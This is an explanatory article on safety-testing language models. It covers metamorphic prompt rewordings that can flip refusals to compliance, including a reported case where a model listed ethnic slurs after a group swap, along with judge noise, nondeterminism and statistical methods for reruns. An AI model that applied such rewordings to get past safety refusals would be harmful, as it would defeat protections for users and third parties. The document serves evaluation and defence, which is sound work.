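Multiple-choice questions make answers much easier to compare. Xing, Huang and Zhao (2026) introduced LLMSafetyChoice, a benchmark of 11,911 multiple-choice questions about content safety in Chinese and English, in *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*. They defined seven relations, each of which transforms the questions differently. Moshood and colleagues describe these as checks that a model's safety behaviour stays consistent when the input changes, which makes them invariance relations. The study covered 11 models, two languages, eight categories per language and eight versions of each question (the original and seven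 transformed ones), for a total of 11 × 2 × 8 × 8 = 1,408 test scenarios. Xing and colleagues concluded that the relations uncover subtle safety vulnerabilities. But choosing a safe option from a list is a different task from refusing a persistent customer, so good results on such a benchmark would not establish that the shop's assistant keeps phone numbers private.

### From a developer's claims to confirmed failures

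Moshood and colleagues based their safety testing method, LEST, on claims developers had made about their own models in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whereas most safety tests start from a benchmark. LEST covers self-harm and mental health, violent and otherwise harmful content, and bias.

Software extracted 178 candidate statements from the system cards, and three researchers judged that 56 were safety claims. They could test 29 of the 56 by prompting the model. Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders could not repeat, 6 concerned one component in isolation, such as a filter, and 3 could not be confirmed or contradicted by any prompt.

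The researchers then looked for prompts that would test the 29 claims. They took 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, and matched each prompt to the claims it tested, excluding claims that only shared its topic. Only 17 of the 29 claims had at least one suitable prompt, so a high score on these prompts would have provided no evidence about the other 12.

Refusal is also sometimes the wrong behaviour to look for. One system card stated that models would occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that complies is behaving as described. The researchers judged that a change from refusal to compliance would contradict 11 of the 29 claims, nine of which had a suitable prompt.

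Next, software changed the 97 prompts in seven ways:

- replacing words with near-synonyms
- inserting an adjective or adverb
- deleting an adjective or adverb
- changing the first person to the third
- changing the third person to the first
- paraphrasing the whole request
- replacing one identity, such as a religion or nationality, with another

The software could apply several changes in a row. It rejected new prompts that were ungrammatical, much less natural than the original or almost identical to it. It also used a similarity score to reject prompts whose meaning seemed too far from the original, but skipped this check after an identity swap. After further selection, 1,836 changed prompts remained, from 87 of the originals.

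Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Three judge models then labelled the answers to the changed prompts by majority vote. Their labels showed 312 apparent changes from refusal to compliance, 126 for Opus 4.8 and 186 for GPT-5.5.

Three researchers read all 312 failures the judges had reported. They first decided whether the changed prompt kept the harmful intent of the original. It did in 88 cases and did not in 159. Another 47 were unclear, and the researchers could not agree on the other 18. They then read the answers in the 88 intact cases and the 47 unclear ones, and found that the model had really complied in 19 (6.1% of the 312), all of them intact cases.

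The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and original prompt that the researchers could test. In one case, Opus 4.8 refused a request for insulting terms about one ethnic group but listed such terms when the software changed the group and the wording. It did so again in all four reruns. The researchers counted this against the system card's claim that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The card made that claim about results on a benchmark of bias questions, so a developer could dispute whether the list contradicts it.

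The researchers found counterexamples to six of the nine claims they could test in this way. One answer can contradict several claims, so six contradicted claims do not mean six separate failures. Four of the six claims come from the Opus 4.8 system card and concern mental health and self-harm. The study's breakdown shows only one confirmed failure by Opus 4.8 on that topic, so the same answer must be the counterexample to all four.

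The people checking the results also disagreed fairly often, with a kappa of 0.557 for reviewing the reported failures and 0.457 for deciding which claims a refusal could test. Another team might have chosen a different set of nine claims. The researchers reviewed only the answers that the judges had flagged, so the study may have missed cases in which a model complied but the judges labelled its answer a refusal. The counts do not apply to the newer models that both developers have since released.

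### Why failures contain so many broken transformations

The researchers also read a sample of 150 changed prompts, chosen regardless of how the models answered. In this sample, 89.3% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28.2% of the prompts that led to reported failures.

The shop's tester could run into the same effect. Suppose the software replaces the neighbour's name with one drawn at random from 50 customers, including the customer who is asking. In 10,000 follow-up prompts, about 200 will ask for the customer's own number. The assistant correctly gives it each time, so a test that counts any disclosed number as a leak wrongly reports about 200 leaks. If the assistant leaks in 0.1% of the other 9,800 prompts, the test also reports about 10 real leaks. The 2% of transformations that are broken therefore cause about 95% of the reported failures.

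More generally, let k be the share of changed prompts that keep the original intent, a the share of these that the test flags, and b the share of the broken ones that it flags. The share of flagged prompts that are intact is then

k·a / (k·a + (1 − k)·b).

When software removes the harmful part of a request, the remaining question is harmless and a good model answers it, which makes b large. For a safe model, a is small, because the model refuses when the harmful part is still there.

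The study's figures suggest that the judges flagged roughly 2.9% of the changed prompts that kept their harmful intent and 61% of the rest. The models had refused the original prompt in 3,417 of the tests with changed prompts, and the judges flagged 312 of these, or 9.1%. Going by the sample of 150, about 893 prompts in 1,000 such tests would keep the harmful intent and 107 would not. The judges would flag about 26 of the 893 and 65 of the 107. These rates are approximate because the estimate of 107 comes from only 16 prompts in the sample, and "the rest" includes prompts whose intent was unclear.

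As models become safer, a larger share of reported failures will be false. If a safer model lowered the flagged share of intact prompts from 2.9% to 0.3%, and nothing else changed, only about 4% of the flagged prompts would be intact, down from 28%. People confirmed 92% of the flags in the fairness tests by Romero-Arjona and colleagues, which flagged 29% of runs, but only 6.1% of the flags in the study by Moshood and colleagues, where the judges flagged 9.1%. The lower flag rate may partly explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models, relations and definitions of failure, so the comparison is only suggestive.

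False alarms also occurred when the transformation kept a prompt's intent. Among the 88 such prompts that were flagged, the researchers confirmed only 19 answers as real compliance. Statistical methods can correct a count for a judge's known error rates, but they cannot repair a prompt whose meaning was lost in the transformation.

Of the frequently used changes, identity swaps had the smallest share of confirmed failures. People confirmed 3 of the 100 flagged prompts whose last change was an identity swap, compared with 8 of 95 for paraphrases. The software had not checked identity swaps for similarity of meaning, because a swap changes the meaning on purpose. A similarity score may not help much anyway, because "What is my neighbour's number?" and "What is my own number?" differ little, but only one asks for private data.

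### Validating a relation

The shop's tester should check a relation before collecting any results that will count:

1. Write down the input relation, the output relation and the conditions for discarding a pair. The shop would discard a pair if the follow-up prompt named the customer who was asking or lost the order number.
2. Generate at least 100 follow-up prompts from randomly chosen source prompts, and have two people judge whether each satisfies the input relation. If none of 100 is broken, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of broken prompts is 3.0%. This is still 30 times the shop's tolerated leak rate, so a clean sample does not remove the need to read the failures later.
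3. Try the comparison on answers whose correct verdict is known. For the shop, these should include two refusals in different words, a refusal in Spanish and a phone number spelled out in words.
4. Run the relation on deliberately faulty assistants, such as one with instructions to reveal every number, to learn which faults it misses.

After the run, the tester should check what the relation reported:

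1. Have two people read every flagged pair, or a random sample if there are too many. They should judge the follow-up prompt before they see the answer, because a leaked number could influence their opinion of what the prompt asked for.
2. Sort the flagged pairs into confirmed violations, broken transformations, mistakes in the comparison and undecided cases, and report all four counts. Moshood and colleagues could not settle whether the prompt kept its intent in 65 of 312 cases, so leaving such cases out can hide a lot of uncertainty.
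3. Read a random sample of the pairs that passed. Some may contain the same leak in both answers or a leak that the comparison missed.
4. When calculating a violation rate, exclude broken prompts from the total as well as from the failures. In the study of the two system cards, 19 confirmed failures in 3,417 tests is 0.56%. Without the roughly 365 tests whose prompts had probably lost their intent, it is 0.62%. The difference would be much larger if half the prompts were broken.
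5. If the failures lead to a change in the transformation or the comparison, repeat the test with new source prompts. Otherwise the tester may have fitted the relation to the very failures it is supposed to assess.

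## Finding out why a safety test changes its result when rerun

The shop's tester asks the assistant 20 times, in the same words, for the phone number on a neighbour's order. The judge labels 14 answers as refusals and 6 as leaks. If the assistant really leaks the number 30% of the time, the shop cannot launch it. But the counts could also be the same if the judge labels ambiguous refusals inconsistently, or if the assistant added a note to the order in one run and read it in the next. Each cause needs a different repair, so the tester has to find the cause before trusting the counts.

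### Changing one thing at a time

For every run, the tester saves the full input (including the assistant's instructions and any records it looked up), the answer, the attempted actions, the verdict, the temperature, the seed, the model identifier and the date. The diagnosis then takes five steps.

| Step | If the results vary | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge each saved answer several times | The judge is noisy | The judge is repeatable, but may be wrong every time |
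| 2. Restore the database, notes and inbox before every run | Something other than leftover state is at work | Leftover state probably caused the earlier variation |
| 3. Rerun at temperature zero | Numerical or serving effects change the answer | These effects are absent or too rare to show |
| 4. Return to the launch temperature and change only the seed | Sampling changes the answer | Violations are absent or too rare to show |
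| 5. Repeat step 4 on another day | If the rate moves by more than chance allows, the model or service has changed | There is no sign of a change |

Rejudging comes first because it takes little effort and because a noisy judge would make the results of every later step harder to interpret. The tester should also rejudge some answers from each later step, since a judge that labels plain refusals consistently may be less consistent on the partial refusals that appear only at higher temperatures.

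A step may show no variation only because it was run too few times. If an effect changes one answer in 20, there is a 36% chance that it will not appear in any of 20 runs.

### Judging the same answer again

When a model gives the same answer on every rerun, only the judge can change the verdict. Larsen checked for this in the revised version of *The Instability of Safety*. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the 876 harmful prompts. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for 9 of those 154 (5.8%). For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave mixed labels for 1 of the 643 prompts with identical answers.

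So the judge alone caused the change on at least 9 of the 81 prompts where Qwen's label changed at temperature zero. If the 5.8% applied to all 876 prompts, the judge would produce mixed labels for about 51 of them. This estimate is rough because identical answers may be easier or harder to judge than others. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

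A little noise can make a stable model look flaky. If a judge randomly mislabels 2% of refusals as leaks, an assistant that refuses in all 20 runs will still get at least one "leak" label 33% of the time.

Judges can be much less consistent than this when they compare two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models each chose the better of two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order was shuffled, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on one benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. These figures are a reason for caution, but they aren't estimates for safety tests, because deciding whether an answer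 contains a phone number should be easier than choosing between two good essays.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Taking a majority vote also helps, although Yagubyan needed 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time.

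Neither remedy makes a judge correct. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, and two of the judges they tested were highly repeatable but strongly biased by position. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its exact scores 97.3% of the time, but its scores for mathematics barely correlated with people's (0.026).

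Larsen compared two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 35,005 answers from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.62. Llama labelled 940 answers as refusals that Haiku labelled as full compliance, while the reverse happened only 6 times. This difference is systematic, and rejudging with either judge alone would not reveal it. Measuring and correcting a judge's errors requires human-labelled answers.

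### Why temperature zero still varies

Temperature zero removes the random draws, but answers can still vary because of the way computers add.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three. Then 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. So (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

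A language model's scores come from very long sums, so their last digits depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why that order changes. In its test, a graphics chip repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and gives exactly the same result each time. This shows that the main cause is not, as many people think, that the chip's parallel cores may finish in an unpredictable order.

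The order of addition depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can add up whole sums by itself, but with a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds their partial totals. The tester's prompt may therefore get slightly different scores at a busy time of day than at a quiet one.

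A tiny difference between runs can change which token the model picks when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the model picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

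Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

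The fix makes the model run more slowly. In another test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the deterministic software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode added to SGLang, a program for running language models.

### How much these effects change test results

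Numerical effects can noticeably change a benchmark score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or a little under three of the competition's 30 problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.92 points. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, both standard deviations fell to zero.

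Refusals seem to change much less often. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave three small models the same prompts in batches of different sizes, again at temperature zero. Automated scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of comparisons, but a reviewer who read 63 apparent changes found only 17 to be genuine. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as treating a reworded refusal as something else. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

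That is higher than the shop's tolerated leak rate of 0.1%, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first counts label changes in both directions. When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The share of labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. The models whose wording changed most between batch sizes also had the most label changes (a correlation of 0.91), so a tester can screen for the problem by comparing texts, without a judge.

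Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspicious cases on one chip. The standard software changed 22 labels, and the batch-invariant version changed none. This is good evidence that the order of addition caused those changes, although all three models tested had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

A tester who finds variation in step 3 can do the same if the shop runs its own model. If another company hosts the model, the tester usually can't control the batch size and can only repeat the prompts at busy and quiet times.

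Numerical effects persist above temperature zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead of text and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most. At the launch temperature, these shifts slightly change the odds of each draw, and the tester sees them only as part of the sampling variation.

### Changing the seed

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a sampled answer is reproducible if each run has the same model, full input, sampling settings, numerical environment and random number generator state, which the seed sets.

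A tester can check whether sampling causes the change by running the prompt twice with each of ten seeds. If the two answers for each seed match but answers for different seeds do not, sampling is the cause. If answers differ even with the same seed, numerical effects or a changed input are also involved. If a hosted service doesn't let the tester set the seed, the tester can only repeat the prompt and compare the variation with that seen at temperature zero.

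The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once among Larsen's five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The changes in the first row cannot come from sampling, so they measure the combined effect of numerical differences and judge noise. Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, but this does not mean the models became less safe. The models complied with the fewest requests (3.0%) at temperature 1, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to count as help.

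These rates are more useful than the study's headline finding that labels changed for 18% to 28% of prompts. That figure pools all 20 settings, which mixes four different systems. Suppose a model always refuses a prompt at temperatures up to 0.7 and always complies at temperature 1. The model is consistent at each temperature, but the pooled figure counts the prompt as unstable. Pooling also makes a label change more likely to appear because it compares 20 answers instead of five.

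Some changes were also between a refusal and a partial answer. On average across the four models, the label changed for 24.9% of prompts when refusal, partial answer and compliance were separate labels. This fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when pooling temperatures. Larsen based this on how often a few answers from Llama 3.1 8B gave the same majority label as the full set. At temperature zero, one answer matched the five-seed majority for 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1, one answer matched for 90.3% and three matched for 94.8%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the full set includes the answers being compared with it, so using all five would always give 100%.

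A bigger problem for safety claims is that a majority label hides violations that happen less than half the time. If the assistant leaks 30% of the time, a majority of three runs will leak 22% of the time, but a majority of 21 runs will leak only 2.6% of the time. Collecting more samples makes the majority label more reliable, but also more likely to hide the leak. Larsen's numbers are suitable for finding a model's usual behaviour, not for showing that violations are rare. They also come from one small model, and larger models may need more or fewer samples.

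### Leftover state and changed models

An agent's next action depends on its whole state, which Hydari and Iqbal describe as the goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the available tools and the environment, such as the clock and the order database. In each round, the model produces text, the software turns it into an action, and the action's result changes the state for the next round. One different token early on may lead the agent to ask the customer a question in one run and look up the account in another. Fixing the seed controls the model's random draws, but a rerun can still differ if a database row has changed.

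Suppose that in the fourteenth run the shop's assistant adds a note to the order saying "customer verified". In each of the next six runs, it reads the note and gives out the number. The tester sees 6 leaks in 20 runs, but the runs are not independent, so the 30% is not a violation rate. The tester can tell from the order of the results, because if the runs were independent, six leaks would all fall in the last six runs only once in 38,760 times.

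The tester can remove this cause by restoring a saved copy of the database, notes and inbox before each run. The tester can also replay recorded tool results, which keeps the model's input the same even if a live service has changed. But a recording is only useful while the agent makes the same requests. If the agent looks up a different order, there is no recorded result to return.

The leftover note may still be a real danger, because customers could trigger it after launch. If so, the tester should test it deliberately by including the earlier conversation in the trial.

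In step 5, the tester looks for changes in the model itself by comparing leak rates, because individual answers vary even when the model stays the same. A small difference in rates is weak evidence of a change. If the true leak rate is 30% on both days, two sets of 20 runs will still differ by two or more leaks about 60% of the time.

If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the tester checks whether the model identifier, the assistant's instructions or the tools have changed. If the judge is a hosted model, it may have changed too, so the tester has it label Monday's saved answers again on Friday. If those verdicts change by more than the noise from step 1, the judge is at least part of the cause.

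### Which variation to keep

Variation from sampling is part of the result, because a customer who asks the assistant for a neighbour's number gets one sampled answer. If 30% of those answers would leak the number, that rate is a property of the assistant. The tester should remove judge noise and files left behind by earlier tests, because these are faults in the test apparatus. Numerical effects belong in the result if customers will use the same servers and software, so the final test should run on the launch setup, even if the tester used batch-invariant kernels for the diagnosis. If the model changed halfway through, the tester has tested two systems and should report them separately.

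Software engineers often treat all variation in a test's results as a fault in the test, which is understandable given how much of their time such variation takes up. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that about 16% of Google's tests were flaky and that one in eleven code changes at GitHub in 2020 had at least one failed build caused by flaky tests.

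*Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests in machine-learning and statistical software. In 45 of them, the cause was randomness in the algorithm. The most common fix, used in 15 of 79 cases, was to adjust the limit in an assertion, the line of a test that compares a result with what the developer expects. Developers set a fixed random seed 12 times, removed the test 10 times, and marked it as flaky 10 times so that the software would rerun it after a failure. In 9 cases they repaired a fault in the program, so a flaky test can point to a real bug.

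Most of these fixes would be dangerous in a safety test. In one project, a test required a model's accuracy on deliberately altered images to stay below 0.06. The accuracy sometimes went higher, so the developers raised the limit to 0.07. The shop would be doing the same if it raised its tolerated rate from 0.1% to 0.3% after seeing two leaks in 1,000 trials.

Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't make the assistant safer. If the assistant leaks 30% of the time, about 70% of seeds will produce a refusal, and a tester who picks one of those will see the test pass every time. A fixed seed is useful for reproducing a leak while investigating it.

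Dutta and colleagues suggest a better method. Their tool, FLASH, runs a test with at least 30 different seeds, continues until the distribution of results settles, and then estimates how often the assertion would fail. It found 11 previously unknown flaky tests, 10 of which the developers confirmed.

Tests of random programs can give consistent results if they judge many samples together. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) applied 17 kinds of test to statistical models written as programs. They call a test theoretically flaky if it could pass on one run and fail on another, and practically flaky if it does so in repeated runs. Fourteen of the 17 kinds were theoretically flaky, but only 6 of the 123 tests gave both results in 200 runs, and all six involved complicated models.

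These tests were of statistical programs, but the shop can apply the same principle to language models. To find prompts that often cause leaks, the tester could run each one 20 times and flag any that cause more than two leaks. This rule has a 96% chance of flagging a prompt with a 30% leak rate, but only a 0.1% chance of flagging one with a 1% leak rate.

### What common rerun policies report

Many teams combine a few reruns into one verdict. If the runs are independent, the chance that the verdict is a failure can be calculated from the true failure rate and the rule for combining the runs.

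| Policy | True rate 1% | True rate 30% | True rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run once | 1% | 30% | 60% |
| Rerun once after a failure, and pass if the rerun passes | 0.01% | 9% | 36% |
| Pass if any of three runs passes | 0.0001% | 2.7% | 22% |
| Take the majority of three runs | 0.03% | 22% | 65% |
| Fail if any of three runs fails | 3% | 66% | 94% |

If an assistant fails a test on 30% of runs, the rule "pass if any of three runs passes" gives a failing result only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, because all three runs must fail. For the same assistant, "fail if any of three runs fails" gives a failing result 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time.

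In ordinary software, counting a test as passed if any rerun succeeds can make sense when a slow network caused the failure and the code is fine. But a confirmed leak of a phone number is still a failure if the model refuses on a later run, because the model has already disclosed the number.

Rerunning only the failures is particularly misleading across a large set of prompts. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 prompts and the assistant leaks 1% of the time on each, ten times the tolerated rate. Running each prompt once produces about ten leaks. If the tester reruns those ten and clears every prompt that passes, the report will show no leaks about 90% of the time.

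The "fail if any fails" rule is a sensible way to look for leaks. But more runs make a failure more likely, so a "failed" verdict means little unless the tester also reports the number of runs.

The tester should keep every valid run and report the counts, such as 6 leaks in 20 runs of this prompt. A rerun may replace an earlier run only if the test setup failed, for example because the database did not reset, and the tester should write the rule for this before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise the tester can too easily find a technical reason to discard a run that leaked and overlook the same problem in a run that passed.

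## Testing a metamorphic relation when both answers are random

A metamorphic relation compares a model's answers to two prompts, and both answers vary by chance. In the earlier example of a blunt and a polite request, if the model leaks 20% of the time on each, a single pair of answers will disagree 32% of the time even though the relation holds exactly. Rerunning the pair and counting disagreements does not help, because about 32% of the reruns will disagree too.

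Testers often keep only the source prompts that the assistant refused, because they want to know whether rewording breaks the refusal. This makes the error worse. If the assistant leaks 20% of the time on both wordings of 1,000 prompt pairs, collecting one answer to each prompt will give about 160 changes from refusal to leak and 160 from leak to refusal. If the tester then drops the 200 or so pairs whose source prompt leaked, only the 160 changes from refusal to leak remain. The leak rate seems to rise from 0% to 20%, although the wording has no effect. The tester can avoid this by collecting new answers to the selected source prompts, which will again leak about 20% of the time.

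Cho and colleagues reran only the tests that had failed. They found that 62% of these failed in most of ten runs and concluded that the failures were not artefacts of randomness. But the ten runs included the original run, in which all of these tests had failed, and about 8% failed only in that run. The researchers did not rerun any of the tests that had passed, so they could not tell how often those would have failed.

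### Comparing rates instead of answers

Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed a solution in 2007, which they called statistical metamorphic testing. As Yoo describes it in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, the tester runs the program N times on the source input and N times on the follow-up input, then applies a hypothesis test to the two sets of outputs. The relation is now between two distributions of outputs instead of two answers.

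With c(x) and c(x′) again standing for the probabilities that the assistant complies with the source and follow-up prompts, each kind of relation has its own null hypothesis:

- Invariance: c(x′) = c(x). A significant difference in either direction is a failure.
- Direction: c(x′) ≤ c(x). Only a significant increase is a failure.
- Contrast: c(x′) is less than, say, 50 percentage points above c(x). Here the assistant passes only if the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

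Yoo tested a program that searches at random for the best set of software features within a budget. Listing the features in a different order should not change how good the results are, so Yoo compared the scores from many runs with each order.

The tester has to sample whatever is random. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, looked for programming faults in software that learns to detect pneumonia in X-rays. Training starts from random values, so they trained several models and compared the models' results on the source and follow-up data. With seven relations, they detected 85.71% of the faults they had planted. The shop's assistant is already trained, so its tester samples answers rather than models.

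The tester also has to choose which property of the outputs to compare. *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* compared the outputs of 1,280 altered versions of a numerical program with the original's. With 500 outputs per sample, comparing averages caught 95 of the altered versions, while comparing how widely the outputs spread caught 189. This choice doesn't arise when each output is a verdict of "leak" or "no leak", because the leak rate determines the whole distribution of verdicts.

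*A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* (2014) reviewed software engineering papers from 2009 and 2010 and found that those on randomized algorithms tended not to account properly for chance.

### Fisher's exact test for one prompt pair

Suppose the tester collects 50 answers to each prompt, restoring the database before every run. The source prompt produces 2 leaks and the follow-up prompt produces 9.

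Fisher's exact test starts from the total of 11 leaks in 100 answers. If the wording makes no difference, the 11 leaks are equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 answers. The probability that exactly k of them fall among the 50 source answers is

C(50, k) × C(50, 11 − k) / C(100, 11),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 0.03% for k = 0, 0.36% for k = 1 and 2.17% for k = 2, a total of 2.56%. A split at least this uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 5.1%. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. At the 5% significance level, the tester narrowly fails to reject equality.

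The observed difference is 14 percentage points, and an interval shows how uncertain it is. Newcombe's method starts with a separate 95% interval for each rate. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small counts, gives 1.1% to 13.5% for the source prompt and 9.8% to 30.8% for the follow-up. The lower limit for the difference is then

0.14 − √((0.18 − 0.098)² + (0.135 − 0.04)²) ≈ 0.015.

A similar calculation gives the upper limit, so the interval runs from 1.5 to 27.1 points.

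This interval excludes zero, although Fisher's test did not reject equality. The results differ because Fisher's test is conservative when counts are small. With 11 leaks in total, it rejects equality at the 5% level only if the split is 1 to 10 or 0 to 11, which happens by chance only 0.8% of the time. The tester should therefore choose the method before seeing the counts.

Testers also need to choose the direction of the test before seeing the results. If the follow-up prompt had added a harmful purpose, a one-sided test would be appropriate, and the result would count as a failure, with a p-value of 2.6%. But a tester who switches to a one-sided test after seeing which prompt leaked more doubles the risk of a false alarm.

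Fifty answers per prompt are too few in this case to tell whether the two rates differ. If the true rates were 4% and 18%, the tester would need about 90 answers to each prompt for an 80% chance of a significant result.

### Testing a relation across many prompts

A result for one prompt pair applies only to that pair. To find out whether politeness matters in general, the tester can collect one source answer and one follow-up answer for each of many prompts and compare them with McNemar's test.

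Suppose that the model leaks only on the polite version in 22 of 500 pairs and only on the blunt version in 8. McNemar's test ignores the other 470 pairs, where the two answers got the same verdict. If the wording makes no difference on average, each of the 30 disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a coin flip. Thirty flips produce 8 or fewer heads 0.8% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 1.6%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the one-sided test to check whether optimizing a model has lowered its accuracy.

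Selecting pairs by their source answer would badly distort the result in this example. If the tester had kept only the pairs whose source prompt was refused, the 8 would be missing, and the resulting split of 22 to 0 would have a one-sided p-value of about one in four million.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies it to 500 pairs of runs from 100 tasks and warns that the five pairs from each task are not independent. It therefore also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse. Five paraphrases of one request to the shop's assistant would raise the same problem.

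Because McNemar's test compares averages, it can miss changes that cancel out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between models and copies of them compressed to use less memory. In 145 of them, both versions had exactly the same benchmark accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Similarly, politeness could cause leaks on some prompts and prevent them on others without changing the average.

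To detect this, the tester needs several answers to each version of each prompt. Pooling all the answers into one table can create a difference that does not exist. Suppose the model leaks in 30% of its answers to one prompt and 2% of its answers to another, whether the wording is blunt or polite. If the tester collects 80 answers to the first prompt and 20 to the second with blunt wording, but 20 and 80 with polite wording, the pooled leak rate will be about 24% for blunt wording and 8% for polite wording.

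A stratified test compares the answers to each prompt only with the answers to its own follow-up. The most common is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which calculates how many leaks each follow-up would be expected to produce if the wording made no difference. If the original prompt leaks in 2 of 50 answers and the follow-up in 9 of 50, the expected number is 5.5, so the follow-up has an excess of 3.5. The test adds up these excesses across prompts and compares the total with what chance would produce. Increases on some prompts can still cancel decreases on others in this total. To detect such opposite effects, the tester can square each prompt's difference before adding and find the p-value by shuffling answers between each prompt and its follow-up.

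### Permutation tests for richer outputs

Shuffling of this kind is the basis of a permutation test, which works with almost any measure of how much two sets of outputs differ. The tester:

1. calculates the difference, T, between the source answers and the follow-up answers
2. mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates T again
3. repeats step 2 many times, say B, and counts how often the shuffled T is at least as large as the original

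With B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + B), so 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.1%. Fisher's exact test is a permutation test for two-valued outcomes that uses a formula instead of shuffling.

A permutation test can detect changes that leave the leak count the same. Suppose the assistant refuses in 40 of 50 runs on each prompt. In the other 10 runs on the source prompt, it asks for proof of identity 8 times and opens the neighbour's order twice. On the follow-up, it asks for proof twice and opens the order 8 times. *AgentProv* (2026) compares agents' choices of tools by summing the squared differences between their frequencies. The same sum for these three responses is T = 0² + 0.12² + 0.12² = 0.0288, and shuffling the runs between the two prompts shows whether that is more than chance would produce.

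When comparing whole texts, the result depends on how the tester measures similarity. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) notes that a measure counting only identical texts as similar can detect any difference with enough samples, but may miss one in a small sample, probably because long answers rarely repeat exactly. Counting the positions at which two texts differ proved more practical for detecting changes to a model, such as compression or further training.

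Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meanings of answers instead. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has four steps:

1. Sample k answers to the source prompt and k to the follow-up prompt.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Score the similarity of every two source answers (P₀) and of every source answer with every follow-up answer (P₁).
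3. Measure how much the distributions of scores in P₀ and P₁ differ. This is the effect size, ω.
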